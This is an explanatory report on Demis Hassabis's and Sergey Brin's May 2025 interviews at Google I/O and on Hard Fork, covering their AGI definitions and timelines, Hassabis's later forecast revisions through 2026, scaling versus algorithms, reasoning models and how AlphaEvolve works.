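# Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin at Google I/O 2025, and Hassabis on Hard Fork

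## The two conversations and who took part

In May 2025 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gave two long interviews around Google I/O, the company's annual conference for software developers. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin joined him for only the first. Both interviews were largely about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches humans across the whole range of mental work. The interviewers asked what would count as AGI, when it might arrive and what building it would take.

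The joint conversation (the "I/O talk") took place on a stage in Mountain View, California, on Tuesday 20 May. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology journalist, asked the questions. He released the recording the next day as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis + Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin* (2025), a 31-minute episode of his show, Big Technology Podcast. The conference's official video, Google for Developers' *Demis Hassabis on the frontiers of AI* (2025), followed on 22 May.

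The second conversation (the "Hard Fork interview") is from Hard Fork, a podcast hosted by Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, and Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer. They recorded it at Google's headquarters on Wednesday 21 May, and it came out two days later as part of a 74-minute episode, The New York Times' *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025). The episode notes list Hassabis as the only guest. The two recordings are easy to confuse because the Hard Fork hosts mention Hassabis's "panel yesterday with Sergey Brin" and ask him to account for a disagreement between the two men. Brin does not take part in the Hard Fork interview and is only discussed, first for his AGI forecast and later for a memo he had sent to Google's staff.

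Hassabis played competitive chess as a child and programmed computer games early in his career before co-founding DeepMind in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. He was cautious in public by the standards of the industry. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) recalled a November 2022 interview, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, in which Hassabis advised against "moving fast and breaking things". He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

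Brin's position was odder. He had far more history at Google than Hassabis but, unlike him, was not answerable for its AI programme. He had retired in 2019 and later returned to work on Google's AI models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) recounted in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*. He sat on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and spent most days with the engineers, but had no part in day-to-day management, according to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030*.

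Brin's appearance was unplanned. Google's session listing announced only Hassabis and the host, Kantrowitz. According to Kantrowitz's own account, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (2025), Brin walked in just after Kantrowitz had put on his microphone. Kantrowitz had prepared for Hassabis and addressed most of his questions to him, so Brin mainly gave short, unrehearsed answers. These deserve a little less weight as considered positions than what Hassabis said, especially since Hassabis had a second chance to explain his views the next day.

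### What Google had just announced

Both conversations lean on things the audience had seen that week, and nearly all of them involve Gemini, Google's main family of general-purpose AI models. Gemini models take in and produce text and also work with images, sound and video. The version current in May 2025 was 2.5, which came as a stronger model called Pro and a cheaper, faster one called Flash. (Confusingly, Gemini is also the name of Google's chatbot app.)

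Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in his published remarks, *Google I/O 2025* (2025), that the app had over 400 million monthly users. He also said that Google's products were processing over 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. A token is a fragment of a word or other data that a model handles as one unit. By August 2026 the app had passed 950 million monthly users, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

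The most relevant announcement for the I/O talk is Deep Think, a mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ordinary chatbots of the time began answering at once, while a reasoning model first uses extra computation to work on the problem, which Hassabis calls "thinking". In Deep Think, the model tries several approaches in parallel and assesses which is the most promising.

Hassabis and Kantrowitz contrast this sort of new technique with scaling, which means improving a model by using more computing power and data with methods that already work. In 2025, people disagreed about whether scaling alone could lead to AGI, and Kantrowitz opened with that question.

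Three other products come up repeatedly. Veo 3 generated video and a soundtrack to go with it, and Hassabis pointed to its handling of light and gravity as a sign that the model had learned some physics. AI Mode was a new tab in Google Search for long questions with many parts, and Google opened it to everyone in the United States that day. Google also showed prototype smart glasses that could answer questions about whatever the wearer was looking at. The glasses drew on Project Astra, Google's research project to build an assistant that sees its user's surroundings through a camera.

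Roose and Newton saw the same keynote but disagreed about what it meant. Roose thought Google was becoming "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is real and near. He recalled that a few years earlier, Google researchers would chuckle at the subject and treat it as a hobby of the DeepMind people in London, whereas senior executives now discussed it openly. To Newton, Google seemed to be plugging AI systems into its existing products, with little sign of anyone starting again from scratch. In his Platformer column, *At Google I/O, everything is changing and normal and scary and chill*, he wrote that other laboratories talked about AGI or superintelligence and added, "Not Google; not today."

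That is a fair description of the keynote. The executives on stage planned a weekend in Nashville and showed home science experiments, and the term AGI does not appear in Pichai's published remarks. But it does not describe the whole day, because Hassabis and Brin spent a good part of half an hour on AGI in their I/O talk. Roose was judging how Google's people talked, while Newton was judging what they shipped, so both can be right. When Roose put his theory to Hassabis, Hassabis accepted the word, called Google DeepMind "the engine room of Google" and said that some of its ethos was perhaps spreading through the rest of the company.

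### What the interviewers asked

Kantrowitz first asked how much improvement was left in current methods, whether most gains still came from scale, and how much models had gained from reasoning. Then he turned to AGI, asking whether the overused term still meant anything, whether the contest would end once one company got there, and whether an AGI would need emotions. He also asked about AlphaEvolve and whether Hassabis was trying to cause an intelligence explosion. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind had announced the week before, is a system in which language models propose programs and the best-scoring ones become the starting point for the next round. Kantrowitz then asked why Brin had returned to Google, and moved on to products.

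With four minutes left, Kantrowitz announced four quick questions. The first was about the future of the web. The second, on whether AGI would come before or after 2030, led to the exchange that made the headlines. The third was about job applicants who use AI.

One substantive product question was why Google's demonstrations so often used a camera. Hassabis said that a general intelligence would have to understand the physical world, and that robots and an assistant that accompanies its user, two large uses, both depended on this. He thought software had held robotics back more than hardware had.

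Kantrowitz also raised "model collapse", the worry that models will get worse as AI-made material fills the internet and ends up in their training data. Hassabis was not very worried. Google puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, in what its models generate, so it can filter that material out. He added that synthetic data can help if someone selects it carefully, and AlphaFold is a good example. Its team had too few experimentally measured proteins, so they used an earlier version of the system to predict about a million structures, kept the 300,000 to 400,000 highest-confidence predictions, and trained the final version on those as well. The watermark is a weaker answer because it identifies only the output of companies that use it, and Hassabis said only that he hoped others would follow.

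The rest of the conversation was lighter. Brin admitted to many mistakes with Google Glass, the smart glasses Google launched and abandoned in the previous decade, and said he had known nothing about consumer electronics supply chains. When they discussed the web in ten years' time, Brin doubted that anyone knew what the world would look like by then, while Hassabis expected a web built for AI agents, which don't need pages laid out for human eyes. Neither man could say much about AI in job interviews because neither had ever been interviewed for a job. Hassabis said we don't live in a simulation, at least not in the sense popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, though he thinks physics is based on information. Brin said the simulation argument would also apply to whoever was running the simulation, and to whoever was simulating them, without end.

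The Hard Fork interview covers some of the same topics in more detail. Roose and Newton began with I/O and the difficulty of designing products on top of a technology that may be twice as good in a year. They then discussed Hassabis's disagreement with Brin over dates, whether progress would come in small steps or one large breakthrough, and the case against giant models. They talked about AlphaEvolve at length before moving on to safety, export controls and China.

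After a break they asked what life might be like with AGI in it, and here Hassabis was at his vaguest. His advice to students was conventional: learn mathematics, science and coding, get very good with the newest AI tools, and expect to keep learning. He said that Google DeepMind had so far stayed away from AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends, and that he would rather build an assistant that shields its owner's attention from social media feeds. (One of the hosts wondered how Google's advertising team would take that.)

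Hassabis expected jobs to follow the usual pattern of technological change for the next five to ten years, with some disrupted and better ones created, and declined to predict beyond that. The hosts pressed him with the case of a start-up where one person did data work that had occupied 75 people at a previous employer, and asked what the other 74 should do. Hassabis suggested they could start their own companies. He offered no evidence that so many new companies would find customers, and his answer does little for people who do not want to found one.

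In the longer term, Hassabis foresaw "radical abundance", in which AI-assisted advances in energy and materials leave plenty for everyone, and he called its distribution a political question. The last few minutes covered whether AI can make art with a soul, the new Pope's interest in AI, and the worst age to be during the AI revolution. He doubted that AI could make such art, and he thought any age was good if one lived to see the revolution.

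### How far to trust the texts

Most people will read these conversations, and none of the written versions is fully reliable. Kantrowitz published the I/O talk "edited lightly for length and clarity", but a paywall begins at the question about Brin's return, so readers without a subscription can't see the 2030 exchange or anything after it. The Singju Post, a website that publishes transcripts, has a fuller but unofficial text. The podcast site Metacast has a full text of the Hard Fork episode, produced by transcription software. It carries a warning about errors, has no speaker labels and at one point has "AlphaFile" instead of AlphaFold.

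The two versions of the I/O talk differ on who said what. In Kantrowitz's version, Hassabis says that a model can use tools, or even other AIs, while it is thinking. The Singju Post attributes this remark to Brin. Kantrowitz is the more reliable source because he was on stage. In The Singju Post's version, the remark also comes in the middle of Brin's turn, after a broken sentence, which is consistent with a missed change of speaker.

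The joke about "sandbagging", or deliberately setting a low target to beat it, is a similar case. The Singju Post attributes "Stop sandbagging" to Hassabis just after he had given the later of the two dates, which makes little sense. VentureBeat's *At Google I/O, Sergey Brin makes surprise appearance* attributes the joke to Brin. The Hard Fork hosts did the same when speaking to Hassabis, and he did not correct them. The Singju Post's speaker labels may be wrong for several lines at that point. It also has Brin joking that he can ask for AGI while Hassabis must deliver it, a joke that Axios, whose reporter was in the room, credits to Hassabis.

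One discrepancy between the two texts changes the meaning of Hassabis's argument. He distinguishes his own demanding standard for AGI from a lower one, which is what "90% of humans can't do" in Kantrowitz's text but what they "can do" in The Singju Post's. The second reading is almost certainly right, because Hassabis immediately calls this level "typical human intelligence", and on Hard Fork the next day he described the lower bar as what a typical individual could do. It is best to check any of these lines against Google's video before quoting it.

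News reports of the talk can frame it misleadingly even when they quote it accurately. VentureBeat's quotations mostly match the transcripts, but its story contrasts a Brin "chasing scale and first-mover advantage" with a Hassabis who warns of overreach. That description of Brin fits poorly with his guess, quoted in the same article, that better algorithms would matter more than more computing power.

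## What they meant by AGI and when they expected it

Kantrowitz told Hassabis on stage that some people in AI wanted to drop the term AGI because overuse had made it meaningless. Hassabis wanted to keep it, but he thought people were confusing two things. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said he might need to write something on the subject with Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, who had helped invent the term about 25 years earlier.

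### Two standards

The lower standard is what a typical person can do. Hassabis said an AI that met it would matter a great deal to the economy and to product designers, but he did not count such an AI as AGI.

He set a higher standard for AGI, which was everything the human brain, as a type of machine, is known to be capable of. He said the brain is the only evidence we have, "maybe in the universe", that general intelligence is possible. Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie had brains with the same basic design as everyone else's, so an AGI would have to be capable of everything such people achieved. No individual meets this standard; Einstein, for example, did not compose operas. A system that did would be more capable than any one person and would already include much of what other people call superintelligence.

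Hassabis did not include feelings among his requirements for AGI. He thought an AGI would need to understand emotion, but that making it imitate emotion would be more or less a design decision and might be undesirable.

Hassabis gave two reasons why the systems of May 2025 fell short of AGI. One was that they were inconsistent. He said anyone using a chatbot could find, within minutes, some school mathematics it got wrong or a basic game it couldn't play, whereas a team of experts should need a couple of months to find an obvious hole in an AGI. This test is imprecise, because a flaw that takes experts two months to find is hardly obvious, and he didn't say how many experts there should be or what they could try. His underlying point is clearer: a general system should not fail at things much easier than those it does well.

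The other shortfall was invention. AI could help prove a mathematical conjecture (a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved), but it could not come up with an important one or with a new theory in physics. On Hard Fork the next day, Hassabis used the example of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. He said that solving a conjecture is "pretty good", but that inventing one that mathematicians consider as significant as Riemann's is much harder.

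Brin offered no definition. He supposed that some company or country would reach AGI first, but he called it "kind of a spectrum", so several might be roughly in range at once. If he is right, AGI won't arrive on any particular day, which makes his forecast hard to check.

### Before or after 2030

Before anyone asked him for a timeline, Hassabis mentioned in an answer about emotions that he thought AGI was "more on a five to 10 year time scale", which left some time to study such questions. When Kantrowitz later asked both men whether AGI would come before or after 2030, Brin said this was a fine line and chose before. Hassabis said "just after".

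The Hard Fork hosts asked what one man was seeing that the other wasn't, since both presumably had the same information and knew the same internal plans. Hassabis replied that just before 2030 and just after it were not very different. Explaining his own date, he said that DeepMind's founders had thought in 2010 that their mission would take roughly 20 years, and "amazingly, we're on track". He put most of his probability on AGI arriving in five to ten years. He said that it was hard to be precise about anything that distant, that nobody knew how many more breakthroughs AGI would need, and that his bar for it was high.

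Most of this explains why any forecast, including Brin's, would be uncertain. Only the high bar could explain why two people with the same information would disagree, and only if Brin had a lower bar in mind, which he never said. They may not have disagreed much. Five to ten years from May 2025 is 2030 to 2035, and "just after 2030" is at the early end of that range. But Hassabis also took a date in the mid-2030s seriously, and Brin's one-word answer doesn't show whether he did too.

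The 20-year plan only weakly supports the date. Hassabis has been consistent, but nobody in 2010 had built anything like today's language models, so the founders can't have based their estimate on how quickly those models would improve.

### How the forecast moved

Hassabis's central estimate for when AGI would arrive barely changed for about a year. At Davos in January 2026, the moderator reminded him that he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He replied that he was still on "the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He had seen remarkable progress, but thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because their output can be verified. Testing a prediction in chemistry or physics may require an experiment, which takes longer.

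He sounded slightly more cautious in India the following month. IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) quoted him as saying AGI could be five to eight years away, and The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he thought it would very likely come after 2030.

By May 2026 he was a little more optimistic. Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn't shying away from AI's biggest questions* (2026) reports that he expected AGI in 2030, "plus or minus a year". He told Axios that he still broadly expected it around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility. He had become more confident that the industry had found the right technical path, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which quotes the Axios interview at length. In a talk at Stanford that month, he estimated three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*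 (2026), from the Chinese news site The Paper. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) also covered the talk.

The biggest change came in October 2026, when Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that he now expected AGI within two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as quoted in *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026). He had by then become Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chairman, as 程 (2026) noted in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

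| When | What Hassabis said | Dates this implies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Most probability five to ten years out | 2030 to 2035 | The New York Times |
| January 2026 | 50% by the end of the decade | Even odds by about 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| February 2026 | Five to eight years | 2031 to 2034 | IANS |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | Fast Company Middle East |
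| May 2026 | Three to five years | 2029 to 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

Hassabis's forecasts should be compared by the dates they imply, because a forecast in "years from now" should shrink by a year every year even if the forecaster learns nothing. Between May 2025 and May 2026, the early end of his range moved only one year, from 2030 to 2029, while the late end moved four, from 2035 to 2031. Over the next five months, the whole range moved earlier. For the first time, all of it fell before 2030, the dividing line Kantrowitz had set, which puts Hassabis on the same side as Brin.

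His reason for changing his forecast in October is less clear. 澎湃新闻 connected the new forecast with Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs, which had raised $2.1 billion and planned to begin its first human trial. But a funding round and a planned drug trial are not much evidence about general intelligence. His comments to Axios in May are more relevant. He said AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were "really happening now" and that one could imagine how useful they would be in another year.

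Hassabis also told Axios that he had described humanity as in the "foothills of the singularity" partly to provoke governments and economists into preparing. Someone who wants to create urgency has a reason to favour short timelines. But he had for years wanted the world to prepare while his date stayed around 2030, so this motive can't fully explain the change.

### Solving a conjecture and inventing one

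In November 2026, 18 months after the Hard Fork interview, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis. The problem had been open for 167 years, so solving it was a far greater feat than anything AI had done in mathematics when Hassabis called solving a conjecture "pretty good". It doesn't meet his test for invention, though, because Riemann posed the question. Hassabis had chosen the example to distinguish posing such a question from answering it.

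In practice the two are harder to separate, since solving an old problem can require new ideas. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article for China's Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026) reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considered this real conceptual progress. The system introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching by brute force. It also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature, and Mullainathan did not think it had made the kind of leap Einstein made.

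There is less evidence about AI's ability to pose questions. At Davos, Hassabis still called coming up with the question or theory the highest level of scientific creativity, and thought one or two ingredients might be missing. In September, 张 similarly concluded that AI was getting better at finding patterns but was not yet good at judging which problems deserved years of effort.

This part of the test would also be slow to mark. A computer can produce thousands of unproved statements, but it's hard to pick one that matters. Hassabis wanted mathematicians to agree that it mattered, which can take decades. David Hilbert put the Riemann hypothesis on his list of open problems in 1900, 41 years after Riemann stated it.

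By early 2026, AI systems' consistency had improved less than their peak ability. They could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, but sometimes made mistakes in elementary mathematics, Hassabis said in a speech that Mathrubhumi (2026) reported. Human experts rarely do this, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain* put his point as experts not failing at easier versions of problems they have already mastered. But his examples are from February, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so they don't establish that one person could still find an obvious flaw in the best models within minutes.

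### The Einstein test

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed a more concrete test of invention, which is to train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to The Asia Business Daily. The cutoff is needed because an ordinary language model has many explanations of relativity in its training data and could repeat them without inventing anything.

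Even so, 1911 is a generous cutoff. Einstein had already published special relativity and his early work on gravity and the bending of light, so the AI would start with some of his most important ideas. A harder version sets the cutoff at 1901 and requires the AI to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity. A system could plausibly pass one version and fail the other.

Several groups have tried something similar, and 张 summarised a report on them in Nature. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on material from before 1900. He then described observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which helped lead to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into independent pulses,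 which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and produced plausible imitations of old physics writing.

Nick Levine and colleagues used a cutoff of 1930, but their model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because historical documents often have the wrong date and scanning introduces further errors. Such leaks would make a success hard to trust. A failure wouldn't be conclusive either. Much less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train their best models, so a model trained on it might simply be too weak to succeed.

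Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the obstacle is more fundamental. His paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction extracts a rule from many examples, and abduction forms a new explanation for something puzzling. Einstein had too little data to arrive at general relativity by induction, and he couldn't deduce its axioms because axioms are where deduction starts. Zahavy therefore argues that language models might derive the theory's consequences from Einstein's assumptions but are "structurally incapable" of making the leap to those assumptions.

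This is a position paper built around one historical case, so it can't show that no language model will ever make such a leap. An experiment by Mullainathan and colleagues gives its argument some support. They gave an AI model data on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would find the law of gravitation. Instead, it came up with a different law for each system, all of them wrong. The failure is striking, but this was a model of orbital mechanics, not one of the strongest general-purpose systems.

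Passing the Einstein test would not be enough to meet Hassabis's definition of AGI. A system that derived general relativity might still be unable to play a simple game, and it would then fail his requirement of consistency. The test is more useful for showing that a system lacks one ability than for deciding whether it meets the whole definition.

### Is AGI too vague to forecast?

Later in the I/O talk, when Kantrowitz asked whether one company would win the race to AGI, Hassabis said it was important for the field to agree on a definition, and that perhaps he and his colleagues should help. The field had not agreed on one by late 2026. That September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that humanity had entered the age of AGI, according to 程. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was asked how many years away AGI was and said he thought it was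 already here, but added that there was no chance of thousands of AI agents founding a company like Nvidia by themselves. The next month, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away.

These men were looking at much the same technology, so a good part of their disagreement must be about what "AGI" means. Some definitions are easy to meet. Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, leads a council whose working definition requires human-like cognitive performance across a range of digital settings. He thought some systems could already do this to some extent. He also called AI "jagged", meaning superhuman at some things and poor at others, and expected AGI to come gradually, a view close to Brin's idea of a spectrum.

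Hassabis said in India that his definition of AGI "has never changed", and the transcripts support him on the points where the Riemann hypothesis might suggest he had raised a high bar even higher. He was already asking for Einstein's achievements and for new conjectures in May 2025, well before AI could do the easier half of his example. He also brought the date forward to 2029, which someone trying to keep AGI permanently out of reach would be unlikely to do.

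The vagueness objection is harder to dismiss. If AI has made great discoveries by the end of 2029 but still makes silly mistakes, Brin could reasonably say his forecast came true, while AGI would not have arrived by Hassabis's definition.

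## How they expected AGI to be built: scale, thinking time and self-improvement

Hassabis told Kantrowitz on stage that existing methods were still producing incredible gains, but that AGI might also need "one or two more new breakthroughs". So he wanted Google to push existing methods as far as data and computing power would take them, while also putting a lot of effort into the next innovation, which might be six months or a year away and bring a tenfold leap.

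The next day, on The New York Times' podcast Hard Fork, the hosts asked Hassabis about an argument against scale that they had heard from Karen Hao, a journalist who had just written a book about AI. In her view, huge general models use enormous amounts of energy and money, and a small specialised model like AlphaFold can do its job without using so much. Hassabis replied that small models often depend on big ones. Google makes its cheap Flash models by distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one. That explains why a company that wants a good small chatbot builds a big one first. It doesn't apply to AlphaFold, which wasn't distilled from a larger model, and Hassabis said he wanted more models like AlphaFold too.

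### Brin's guess about algorithms

Brin agreed that AGI would take both better algorithms and more computing power, but guessed that the algorithms would matter more. His analogy was the n-body problem, which involves predicting how bodies such as the stars in a galaxy move under one another's gravity. The obvious method calculates the pull between every pair, so a million stars need about 500 billion calculations for each step forward in time. In the 1980s, researchers realised they could treat a distant clump of stars as one heavy object. This cuts the work to roughly N log N calculations for N stars, or about 20 million for a million stars.

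That is 25,000 times fewer calculations, although each one takes more work in the cleverer method. If computers double in power every two years, they take almost 30 years to improve that much. The reduction is smaller for smaller problems, only about fiftyfold for a thousand stars, so the better algorithm became more valuable as computers grew powerful enough to simulate more stars.

This comparison is harder to make for language models, because there is no fixed right answer and researchers have to infer progress from test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, which would let a developer match last year's model with about a sixth of the computing power.

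A year later, Brin's guess got support from Kaplan (2026), who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, a rival company that makes the Claude models, so he knows how much computing power went into them. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

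But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better training methods largely through experiments, and a lab with fewer chips can run fewer of them. This makes Brin's two sources of progress harder to separate in AI than in astronomy, where people could work out the better method on paper.

### What thinking adds

Hassabis used DeepMind's game-playing systems, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, to explain the value of thinking. Each had a neural network that suggested promising moves for a position and estimated who was winning. A search then explored possible continuations before the system chose a move. With the search turned off, the system played the network's first suggestion. Hassabis said this version was perhaps master level, while the full system was far better than any world champion, a difference of more than 600 Elo between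 the two versions.

Elo is a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 600 points higher has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−600/400)), or about 0.97. Over 100 games, the version that thinks should score about 97 points, counting a draw as half a point.

The published gap is much larger. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. At a gap of 2,130 points, the formula gives the weaker version about one win in 200,000 games. That prediction is too extreme to check by playing the games, but the gap is clearly far more than 600. Hassabis had said "600 Elo plus" and was talking about chess as well as Go, so he wasn't wrong, but he understated the gap in Go.

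Brin recalled that it would take 5,000 times as much training to do as well without the search. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives no such figure, but a later study makes it plausible. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained many systems to play Hex, a simpler board game, and found that ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search. In the rating games, AlphaGo Zero had five seconds per move, enough for roughly 20,000 simulated continuations. At the ratio Jones found for Hex, replacing all of that search would take about 4,500 times more training, which is close to Brin's number. However, Jones's boards were no larger than 9 by 9, and the ratio may be different for Go.

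Thinking moves some of a model's computation from training to use, so the model still needs chips every time someone asks a question. Hassabis gave this as one reason Google would need many more data centres. He thought it would be worth letting a model think for a very long time on very difficult and valuable tasks.

Deep Think spends some of this extra computation on parallel attempts at the same problem. If a model solves a problem on one try in five, ten independent tries have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of including at least one success. In practice the gain is smaller because attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes. The model also has to recognise which attempt was right. A finished game of Go has a clear winner, but there may be no such check on legal advice. Asked whether Deep Think was one of the missing breakthroughs, Hassabis said it was "maybe part of one".

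### Why a plan needs an accurate world model

Go's rules also specify exactly what the board will look like after any move, so a program can search 50 moves ahead without getting the position wrong. A household robot has no such rules for what happens when it pulls a plate from the bottom of a stack, so it has to rely on a world model, its own internal model of how its surroundings behave.

Hassabis warned that such models contain errors, which can compound over a long plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets every step of a 100-step plan right only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 95% per step, the figure is below 1%. More thinking won't necessarily help, because the model may just plan further ahead from a wrong prediction. A robot can limit these errors by looking again and making a new plan after every few steps, but this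 won't undo any damage it has already done.

Hassabis therefore thought AGI would need much more accurate world models. Veo 3's physics encouraged him, since he used to program such effects by hand for computer games. But it is only weak evidence that such a model could plan, because a video can look convincing even when its physics is slightly off, and slight errors build up over the steps of a plan.

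The later evidence is stronger for thinking itself. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, driven by reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the change on the group's own index to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast. That was five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Laboratories were also using more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, so thinking probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration.

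### How AlphaEvolve works

Hassabis also wanted to combine language models with quite different techniques, and AlphaEvolve was his main example. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the system's white paper, describes how it improved the way Google assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. Engineers began with the rule Google already used and a simulator that could test any replacement on past workloads.

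AlphaEvolve takes an earlier version of the program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model responds with an edit to the code. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the new program in the simulator and stores it in the database with its score. It then repeats the process, favouring programs that scored well but keeping some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

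Two models propose the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and supplies most of the ideas, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies a better one. When the researchers left out the evolution and gave the models the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse. AlphaEvolve's success therefore did not come just from asking a good model many times.

The scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found is only a few lines long. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle, and the new rule leaves less capacity unused for this reason. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The rule had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

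AlphaEvolve also helped train Gemini, the model it runs on. It found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made the operation 23% faster but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, which implies that the operation had taken about a twentieth of that time.

The chip-design result was less impressive than it sounded. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the code for an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in an upcoming AI chip. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that design software used later in the process independently found the same improvement. Google DeepMind left this out of its announcement.

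The best-known result is in pure mathematics. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it at two levels handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but mathematicians can't use them recursively to multiply larger matrices. The improvement is small, but it was the first in this setting in 56 years.

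The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

### Why the answers must be checkable

On Hard Fork, Hassabis mentioned an evaluation function, but then said that the Flash model generated possibilities while the Pro model critiqued them and decided which were promising enough for the next round. According to the white paper, by contrast, both models propose changes, and the scores from running the programs determine which ones survive. A language model can optionally grade qualities that are hard to test automatically, such as simplicity, but the researchers had not optimised AlphaEvolve for this.

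If a language model scored the candidate programs, AlphaEvolve could work on any question whose answers a model can assess, but it would also be vulnerable to the model's mistakes. An evolutionary search tries thousands of candidates and keeps whatever scores well. If a bad program can get a high score, one probably will, and later rounds will build on it. A strict automatic test makes this much less likely.

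The need for such a test is also AlphaEvolve's main limitation. It suits mathematics and computing, where a computer can run a candidate and measure the result. It can't handle a chemistry problem if someone has to test every candidate by hand in a laboratory. Hassabis likewise said that AlphaEvolve was still confined to "provably correct" domains.

One of the Hard Fork hosts had learned about the white paper from an AI-generated podcast and thought the researchers had made the model more creative by forcing it to hallucinate. Hassabis went along with this, saying that most crazy ideas make no sense but that one or two may lead somewhere valuable. His general point is sound, but the host had probably misunderstood the paper. In it, "hallucination" refers to code that AlphaEvolve wrote for the matrix problem. The code randomly replaces some numbers to widen the search and is unrelated to a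 language model making up facts.

People still have to write the test, which can be the hard part. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up paper, notes that the user typically provides the test, or evaluator. Google DeepMind said that its team set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours. But in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. A first version of a test may be quick to write, but one that captures what the expert wants takes much longer. Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, later announced that AlphaEvolve was generally available to the company's cloud customers, who will face the same problem.

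### Could AI improve itself?

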